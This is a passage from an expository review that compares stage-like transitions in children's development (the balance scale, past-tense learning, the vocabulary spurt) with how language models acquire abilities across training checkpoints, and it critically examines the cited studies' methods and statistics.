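Siegler gave each child 24 problems and classified the child as using a rule if fewer than four answers departed from it. About 90 per cent of the children fitted one of the rules. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, object that this cut-off is arbitrary. They used *latent class analysis*, which finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers and tests how many groups are needed to fit the data. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale*, reply that this method assumes separate groups from the start.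 Hidden Markov models of training runs have the same weakness, because they assume separate states.

### A network that learned weight before distance

James McClelland built a rule-free network for this task and described it in *Parallel distributed processing* in 1989. For each side, it has one input unit for each possible number of weights and one for each possible distance, making 20 in total. Two hidden units receive only the weight information and two receive only the distance information. All four hidden units feed two output units, for "left side down" and "right side down". If both outputs are near one half, the answer counts as "balance".

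With one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side of the balance scale, there are 625 possible problems. The weights differ between the two sides in 80 per cent of them, and the distances also differ in 80 per cent. McClelland added nine extra copies of each of the 125 problems in which the distances are equal. In the enlarged set of 1,750, the weights still differ in 80 per cent of the problems, but the distances differ in only 29 per cent. Problems in which only the weights differ outnumber those in which only the distances differ by ten to one.

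On each pass, the network trained on this set in a new random order. Its answers first resembled Rule I and later Rule II, although the data and the learning rate never changed. Schapiro and McClelland attribute such rule-like behaviour to small, steady changes in the connections.

The training mixture nevertheless determines which quantity the network learns first, because the network and the multiplication it has to learn both treat weight and distance identically. If McClelland had instead copied the problems with equal weights, the network should have learned distance before weight. Without any copies, neither quantity would have a systematic advantage. The data determine the order in the same way in the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved.

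It is uncertain whether children favour weight for this reason. Schapiro and McClelland point out that distance may be harder to grasp because it depends on the positions of the weights and the centre of the scale.

In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar (1996) repeated McClelland's simulations and looked for stage transitions using tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of any, and concluded that networks of this type cannot reproduce the discontinuities found in children. In a second study, their networks behaved as if they had learned links between particular inputs and answers instead of general rules.

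### Hysteresis in children

The best evidence that children change abruptly on this task comes from Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*. They tested 314 children aged 6 to 10, and another 302 in a second experiment. They looked for five flags of abrupt change and found all but divergence.

Their hysteresis test used nine problems with two weights on each side. The difference in distance was one peg in the first problem, rose to five, and then fell back to one. A child who uses Rule I gets all nine wrong, and a child who uses Rule II gets all nine right, so only children who change during the test can show hysteresis. Suppose a child is wrong on the first three problems, right on the next four and wrong on the last two. This child fails at a difference of three pegs when the difference is rising but succeeds at three pegs when it is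 falling, which is hysteresis.

If the child instead changes answers at the same difference whether it is increasing or decreasing, the pattern follows the *Maxwell convention*. Gradual sensitivity to distance would produce this pattern, because a large difference is easier to notice than a small one. In a third pattern, the sudden jump, a child starts answering correctly and never returns to the wrong answer.

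Schapiro and McClelland counted only seven children who showed hysteresis in the first experiment, along with 26 who showed a sudden jump and 11 who followed the Maxwell convention. In a control test that varied the greyness of the weights instead, nine children showed a jump and none showed either of the other patterns.

Seven children are not many, and the effect was small for some of them. For three, the two changes were only one step apart, a pattern that a single slip or lucky guess can produce. A child with gradual sensitivity might answer only the middle three of the nine problems correctly. A lucky guess on the seventh would then make the child's answers match the example of hysteresis above. The control test does not rule this out, because all its problems used the same distance.

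The evidence for bimodality is stronger. On the scored part of the first test, children using Rule I should score 1 and those using Rule II should score 4. About 52 per cent of the children scored 1 and 24 per cent scored 4. Only a few children, 13 per cent, fell between the two groups with scores of 2 or 3.

### A continuous network that shows the same flags

When Schapiro and McClelland gave the same problems to the original network, its scores also fell into two groups. It never showed hysteresis or a sudden jump, but neither was possible in this test. They had frozen its connections, and it had no randomness, so it always gave the same answer to the same problem.

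They then made two additions. One was random noise in the processing. The other was a form of attention, with separate *gain* values g for weight and distance that scale the input to the hidden units:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−g · input))

After each problem, the network converts its outputs into a definite answer. Outputs of 0.83 and 0.21, for example, become 1 and 0, which means "left side down". The network then adjusts both gains to bring its outputs closer to that answer. If a large difference in distance led to the answer, distance may have more influence in the next problem, even though the network receives no feedback on whether it was right.

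They tested 30 such networks after each of 56 training passes and treated each test as a different child:

| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell convention | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Any of these in the control test | 2.9% | 0% | 1.0% |

The extended network therefore showed the same four flags as the children, though its connections had changed gradually during training. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that the flags are weaker evidence of discontinuity than psychologists had thought, and that most children probably change gradually too.

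Schapiro and McClelland's model fits the rates of hysteresis well but underestimates how often large changes occur. Among children who scored 1 on the first test, about 35 per cent did better on a similar test afterwards, compared with 12 per cent for the network. Of the children who improved, 37 per cent went straight to 4, while only 11 per cent of the network's improvements were that large. Adding more noise did not close the gap. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly, perhaps by adopting an explicit rule.

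The result also leaves open whether the network's own behaviour is discontinuous. Schapiro and McClelland think it is not, because most of its changes were small. But a gradual mechanism is not evidence against a discontinuity, since the causes in the cusp model also change gradually. And a network that strengthens its attention in response to its own answers has a feedback loop, which could create two stable states. A test could bring two copies of the same network to the same intermediate problem, one from easier problems and one from harder ones, and then repeat that problem many times without noise. If their answers stayed different, the network would have two stable states, as the cusp model requires. If their answers converged, the hysteresis would be only a temporary effect of the earlier problems.

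The flags alone cannot reveal the mechanism, as a rival model shows. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), by van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, describes a program that either uses distance or ignores it. Each use of distance makes the next more likely. According to Schapiro and McClelland, the program can produce all three patterns from the hysteresis test, depending on how strong this effect is. But van Rijn and colleagues had not shown that it produces them as often as children do.

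Later experiments show that these transitions depend on the situation as well as the child. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, tested 420 children. After a short series of problems in which the difference in distance grew, an estimated 46 per cent of the children using Rule I moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw the right answers. Only 6 per cent did so after control problems without the answers. Most of those who moved to Rule II were still using it two weeks later. Seeing the right answers also led many children to move from Rule II to Rule III, but that change did not last.

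The same task can also make children look more or less stage-like depending on its format. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) compared statistical models of children's answers in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*. A model with separate rules best described the answers of 779 children tested on paper, but a model that combined rules with gradual sensitivity better described those of 808 children who practised online, with time pressure, rewards and immediate feedback.

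### The past tense and a sudden change of vocabulary

In the balance-scale network, stages appeared while the training data stayed the same. In an earlier and more famous simulation of how children learn the English past tense, the experimenters changed the data partway through. Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, later sometimes say "goed", and finally return to "went", a pattern psychologists call a *U-shaped* learning curve. The traditional explanation was that children first memorise past tenses, then discover the rule of adding "-ed" and apply it too widely.

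In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985, final version 1986), Rumelhart and McClelland showed that a network could produce this pattern without an explicit rule. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, they added 410 more verbs at once, most of them regular, which raised the regular share from 20 to 80 per cent. The network then began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and slowly relearned the correct forms.

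Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in 1988 that the sudden change in vocabulary had caused the errors. They pointed out that the share of regular verbs in children's vocabularies stays fairly stable when such errors begin. If they were right, the dip resulted from the choice of training schedule and was not evidence of a built-in stage.

In 1991, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman reported simulations that tested what happens without the sudden change, using a fixed vocabulary of invented verbs. The networks still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, but at different times for different verbs. Competition between regular and irregular patterns was therefore enough to cause temporary errors. Rumelhart and McClelland's abrupt expansion of the vocabulary had probably made many of these errors happen at the same time, producing something like a stage.

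In 1993, Plunkett and Marchman trained a network on 20 verbs and gradually added more. The network treated each verb separately at first, then began to apply general patterns once its vocabulary reached a critical size. The vocabulary growth was part of the training schedule, like Elman's gradually growing memory, but it had no single large step. Gary Marcus objected in 1995 that the errors in this simulation still followed an abrupt change in the training regime. Repeating the simulation with that change at different times could settle the point, because errors caused by the schedule should move with the change.

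### The vocabulary spurt

Many toddlers seem to learn words slowly at first and then much faster, often during the second half of their second year. Psychologists call this the *vocabulary spurt*. Some attributed it to a new insight, such as the discovery that everything has a name.

Bob McMurray argued in 2007 that children can start picking up words more quickly without any change in how they learn. Suppose a child learns many words at the same time, and each word needs a certain amount of exposure, with harder words needing more. If few words are easy and many are moderately hard, the number of new words per month will rise even though the child gets no better at learning.

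A simple calculation shows the effect. Take 10,000 words, and suppose the ages at which a child learns them follow a bell curve with a mean of 48 months and a standard deviation of 12:

| Age in months | Words known | New words in the previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | |
| 18 | 62 | 48 |
| 24 | 228 | 166 |
| 30 | 668 | 440 |

The child learns more than three times as many words between 18 and 24 months as in the six months before. This increase depends on how difficulty varies between words, not on any event at 18 months. If learning times were spread evenly, the child would gain words at a constant rate. If every word took equally long, the child would learn them all at the same time, as with the uniform biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

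McMurray's argument shows that a vocabulary spurt does not require a special cause, but it does not prove that children lack one. To find out, researchers need to examine how individual children's vocabularies grow. A simple rule, such as dating the spurt to the first month with more than 20 new words, cannot settle the question, because any child whose learning steadily accelerates will eventually exceed that number.

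Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent had used a stricter definition in 2004. They argued that a true spurt should be a transition from a slow rate of learning to a faster one. They compared an S-shaped curve, which has such a transition, with a curve that accelerates without one. Only five of the 38 children they studied met the criterion. For most children, the apparent jump was probably gradual acceleration, though a few may have had a real transition.

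## Comparing language models in training with children

Researchers now give language models many of the tests that psychologists use with people, and often describe the results as "development", a word they use for three different comparisons. Some researchers rank finished models of different sizes on Piaget's tasks. Others follow a model through its training checkpoints and compare its progress with children's ages. A third group examines whether models and children acquire the same skills in the same order. Ranking finished models doesn't show when any of them learned a skill, and models and children could learn skills in the same order without either improving suddenly.

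### Assigning an age to a finished model

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's four stages. One conservation question asks about the total mass of a stone after it splits in two. The researchers gave samples of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and kept 141 of the completed questionnaires. Scores rose with age (correlation of about 0.72).

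To correct for guessing, they scored each answer as

score = (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the number of options. With four options, a wrong answer costs a third of a point, so someone who always guesses averages zero. A regression then converted the average scores for the four stages into an age. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent:

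| Model | Object constancy (stage 1) | Use of symbols (stage 2) | Conservation (stage 3) | Deduction (stage 4) | Planning (stage 4) | Assigned age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | −16.0 | 26.3 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion weights | −4.0 | 41.1 | 13.5 | −0.8 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat, 70 billion weights | 52.1 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.0 | 90.6 | 65.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 16.1 |
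| GPT-4 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| Adults | 100.0 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 21.5 |

The ages that the regression assigns to language models are less meaningful than they appear. The smallest OPT model averages only 7 per cent over the ten abilities, yet its assigned age is 4.8 years, younger than anyone who took the test. GPT-3.5-Turbo has an assigned age of 16, although it scores little better than chance on planning. Both OPT models also fail on object constancy, which comes first in Piaget's theory, but score above chance on symbols and conservation.

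Wang and colleagues tested whether advanced abilities depend on earlier ones by telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that it lacked one ability and then testing it on the others. Scores on the other abilities fell, and the researchers conclude that the abilities depend on one another much as they do in people. But the prompt for object constancy asked the model to imagine being a child under two and mentioned Piaget's theory by name. A model that accurately imitates a child that young should fail most of the questions, whether or not its abilities depend on one another.

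The researchers acknowledge that they did not test models at different points in training. Their ranking therefore compares only finished models, and cannot show whether any of them passed through Piaget's stages.

### The window of maximal alignment

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, did follow models through training. They chose four kinds of task from tests of human intelligence:

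| Ability | A typical human result | What the researchers measured in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People compare 2 and 9 faster than 8 and 9 | Whether the model's representations of two numbers are less similar when the numbers are further apart |
| Language | People recognise which of two sentences is acceptable | Accuracy on BLiMP |
| Concepts | People find a pigeon a more typical bird than an ostrich | Correlation between the model's ranking of category members and people's |
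| Fluid reasoning | People find the missing piece of an abstract pattern | Accuracy on a text version of Raven's matrices, a standard pattern test |

Of the ten model families in the study, only Amber and Pythia had intermediate checkpoints. Amber's were 4 billion tokens apart, which was too far to track development. The developmental results therefore come only from Pythia, which has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each.

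On all four tasks, the models improved steadily during a period somewhere between 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training. Shah and colleagues call this a "window of maximal alignment to human cognitive development". They compare the model at the start of the window to a newborn, who already has some structure to learn with. After the window, the number and concept measures became unstable, while language and fluid reasoning continued to improve.

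The window is the period in which a model quickly becomes more accurate or more like people in general. Despite its name, it does not come from matching checkpoints to children of particular ages. The language and reasoning scores are the share of correct answers, and the typicality ratings come from adults. Even the likeness to people in general can be weak, since on concepts the fully trained Pythia models' correlations with people's ratings were never above 0.3.

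The comparison with children rests only on the order in which the abilities develop. The models developed language mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and fluid reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Children likewise acquire much of their language before school, while their fluid reasoning improves later and for longer. Shah and colleagues describe the match as weak, which is fair because the models' two periods overlap for 6 billion tokens, and two abilities in a random order would match the children's order half the time.

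The improvement within the window is also gradual. The researchers describe it as roughly linear when training is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A score that rises in a straight line on such a plot, from 250 million to 7 billion tokens, has a sharpness of about 3.5, which is more gradual than the 1.6 of a constant climb from the first step of training. The improvement looks sudden only against the whole run, because all four windows end within the first 7 per cent of training.

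### Grammar in 48 training runs

A shared order of acquisition is easier to test, because researchers can train the same model many times. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, each with a different seed for the initial weights and data order. Every 100 training steps, they ran 96 tests on each model, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the tests.

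Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned when a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy. The order in which models learned the skills had an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of runs. Liu and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.81 between different models, but they used fixed pass marks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Evanson and colleagues also left out skills that the models never learned, so ties among those skills cannot inflate the agreement.

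In the groups of skills that models learned early, midway and late in training, 95 per cent of the tests improved within the first 300 steps. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning. In sequential learning, which a strict stage theory would predict, a harder skill starts to develop only after an easier one is complete.

Evanson and colleagues compared the models with children using an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months. That study divided the development of grammar into three stages, and Evanson and colleagues chose one structure from each: simple sentences, questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 training runs, the model learned to match verbs with their subjects in these structures in the same order that the children began to use them.

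The researchers put the probability of this result by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, treating the runs as independent. But all the runs shared one corpus and one architecture. If these produce the same order in nearly every run, there is effectively only one order to compare with the children's, and with three structures a random order has a one in six chance of matching. The many runs are therefore strong evidence that the models learn in the same order as each other, but much weaker evidence that they develop like children.

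The measures also differ. A child counted as having learned a structure if the child used it in a recording of about 151 utterances. A structure used once in 300 utterances would be missing from about 60 per cent of such recordings, so rare structures would seem to develop late even in children who already knew them. Models may also learn rare structures late, because they see fewer examples. Evanson and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether frequency or complexity determines the models' order.

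The models got some sentences right by matching the verb to the nearest noun, a shortcut that fails in "the cat of the ladies is hungry". On relative clauses where the shortcut fails, they never did better than chance. So although their overall scores reached the children's third stage, they had not learned the grammar that defines it. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on 40 gigabytes of text instead of 181 megabytes, scored above 75 per cent on the same clauses.

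### School mathematics

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) compared models with a school curriculum instead of with children. The researchers generated 4,900 problems from the Common Core, the mathematics standards that 41 American states use, covering kindergarten to eighth grade, and tested checkpoints of Pythia, Amber and OLMo 2 on them. Because the problems were new, the models could not have memorised their answers from the web.

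On average, the models did better on skills from earlier grades throughout training, although nobody had sorted their training text by grade. One exception was calculating with exponents, a sixth-grade skill that the models learned quickly because they could memorise the answers for small numbers. Another was that Amber did consistently better on problems with two-digit answers than on those with one-digit answers.

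The exception for exponents shows why a school curriculum is a poor substitute for a developmental sequence. Mishra and colleagues point out that children could also memorise small powers earlier, but learn them late because schools teach them late. The order in which children learn mathematics therefore comes partly from a planned schedule. Where language models learn skills in the same order, the reason may be the difficulty of the skills, or the way people write about mathematics, rather than a sequence built into both children and networks.

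The researchers also looked for sudden gains, but all the skills tended to improve smoothly across checkpoints, and none appeared at a single point in training. A model can evidently learn skills largely in the order schools teach them without passing through abrupt stages.

### Facts before false beliefs

The order in which abilities appear is more informative when theory predicts that one ability depends on another. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested such a prediction with the false-belief task, which psychologists use to study how people reason about what others believe. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right continuation is "garage". In other versions, David sees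 Marta move it.

The researchers also tested *situation modelling*, the ability to track plain facts such as where the wine started and who moved it, which they expected to develop first. Pythia models of every size tested and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance on the false-belief task. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, late in the main phase of pretraining and after far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. In the largest model, situation modelling generally improved earlier than false-belief performance and reached higher scores.

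That order fits the prediction, but the details fit it less well. The largest model never learned to identify who had first placed the object, even though it needs this fact to work out which character could be mistaken. When asked about Marta, who always knew where the object was, the model still tended to choose the old location if David had a false belief. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about beliefs.

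They also saw sudden changes late in pretraining. Accuracy fell on some stories in which David knew the truth, while it rose on others in which he did not. A single shift towards naming the old location would cause both changes. The right-or-wrong scoring could make such a shift look abrupt, as could the wide gaps between late checkpoints, which the researchers chose at logarithmic intervals.

The largest model's clearest gain on the hardest stories came during post-training. In these stories David has a false belief, but the text does not use the word "thinks". The gain followed a planned change in training, so it is not evidence of a stage that the model would have reached on unchanged data.

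### Could the order of the data explain the trajectories?

Shah and Varma (2025) warn in *The potential* that developmental trajectories in models might be artefacts of the order of the pretraining text. If the first billion tokens happened to contain few puzzles, a model's fluid reasoning might develop late for that reason alone. Both had worked on the Pythia study, which raised the same possibility but called it unlikely.

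All eight Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so agreement between them cannot rule out an effect of that order. Shuffling makes such an effect implausible for common kinds of text. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent of them contain arithmetic. A billion tokens of shuffled text would then include about 10,000 such documents, give or take 100, so arithmetic would appear at almost the same rate throughout training. Chance could still matter for very rare text or during the first few steps.

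The 48 grammar runs are more direct evidence against the objection, because each used a different data order and their results still largely agreed. The fifty *PolyPythias* runs also used different data orders and passed through the same broad phases, with two exceptions. But no one has repeated the tests of number, concepts and fluid reasoning on models trained with different data orders. Researchers could do so with the existing *PolyPythias* checkpoints, at least for models with up to 410 million weights.

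However, shuffling the training data differently is only a mild test of data order, and it leaves the proportions of text unchanged. Elgaar and Amiri's sorted corpora were a harder test, but nobody measured when the models in those runs acquired their skills.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that even a close resemblance between a model's learning curve and a child's is only a correlation and does not show that the two learn by the same mechanism. They call for experiments that change the training regime, the order of the data or the architecture to test whether development changes as a theory predicts. They point to BabyLM, a research challenge that limits models to training conditions closer to a child's, as one opportunity.

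Researchers could settle the question that the grammar study left open by making relative clauses as common as simple sentences in the training text. The delay in learning relative clauses should then shrink if frequency causes it, and stay about the same if complexity does. The test sentences would have to rule out the nearest-noun shortcut, or the experiment would only measure how soon the models learn that shortcut.

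### Piaget's four claims applied to language models

Of Piaget's claims, researchers have tested the fixed order most thoroughly. Different models acquire abilities in similar orders, but the evidence that children share this order comes from three grammatical structures and two broad abilities. The order of the school curriculum adds little evidence, since teachers partly determine it. None of these studies tracked a model's performance on Piaget's own tasks, such as conservation, during training. Wang and colleagues have released their questions, so other researchers could try them on the public checkpoints of OLMo 2.

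There is partial evidence that stages differ in kind. To test this, researchers need questions on which an old method and a new one give different answers, like Siegler's balance problems. The sentences on which the nearest-noun shortcut fails are questions of this kind. Models also change method, though gradually, when they shift from predicting by word frequency to predicting by longer sequences. Neither case shows that a model relies on one method throughout a period of training, as the definition of a stage requires.

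The claim that one structure governs each stage has been tested least, and the available results count against it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 49 per cent on judging how statements relate, 27.5 per cent on deduction and 6.7 per cent on planning, although all three belong to Piaget's fourth stage. The largest OLMo 2 model could often report a character's false belief but not the fact that explained it. A direct test would record when many skills emerge in many training runs and check whether skills from the same stage emerge closer together than those from different stages.

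Evidence for abrupt reorganisation comes mainly from studies that did not involve children. Kendiukhov reports that in Olsson and colleagues' models, the benefit of earlier text rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as induction heads formed, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. This change falls within the windows for both language and fluid reasoning in Pythia, but no one has shown that it caused the gains there. Kendiukhov also describes research in which the circuit that stores a new fact changes structure rapidly, then keeps its new structure while training refines it. That resembles a reorganisation followed by a stable period, but on the scale of single facts rather than a whole way of thinking.

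Researchers have looked for some catastrophe flags in neural networks, mainly sudden jumps and two-peaked scores, but none of these comparisons with children tested for hysteresis. An experimenter could test for it by using the data mixture as the control variable. Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million weights learned biographies only once their share of the training text passed a threshold between 30 and 40 per cent. The experimenter could raise that share in small steps from 25 to 45 per cent and then lower it again. If the model still knew the biographies when the share returned to 30 per cent, the cause could be hysteresis or slow forgetting. To distinguish the two, the model would have to train at each share until its score stopped changing.
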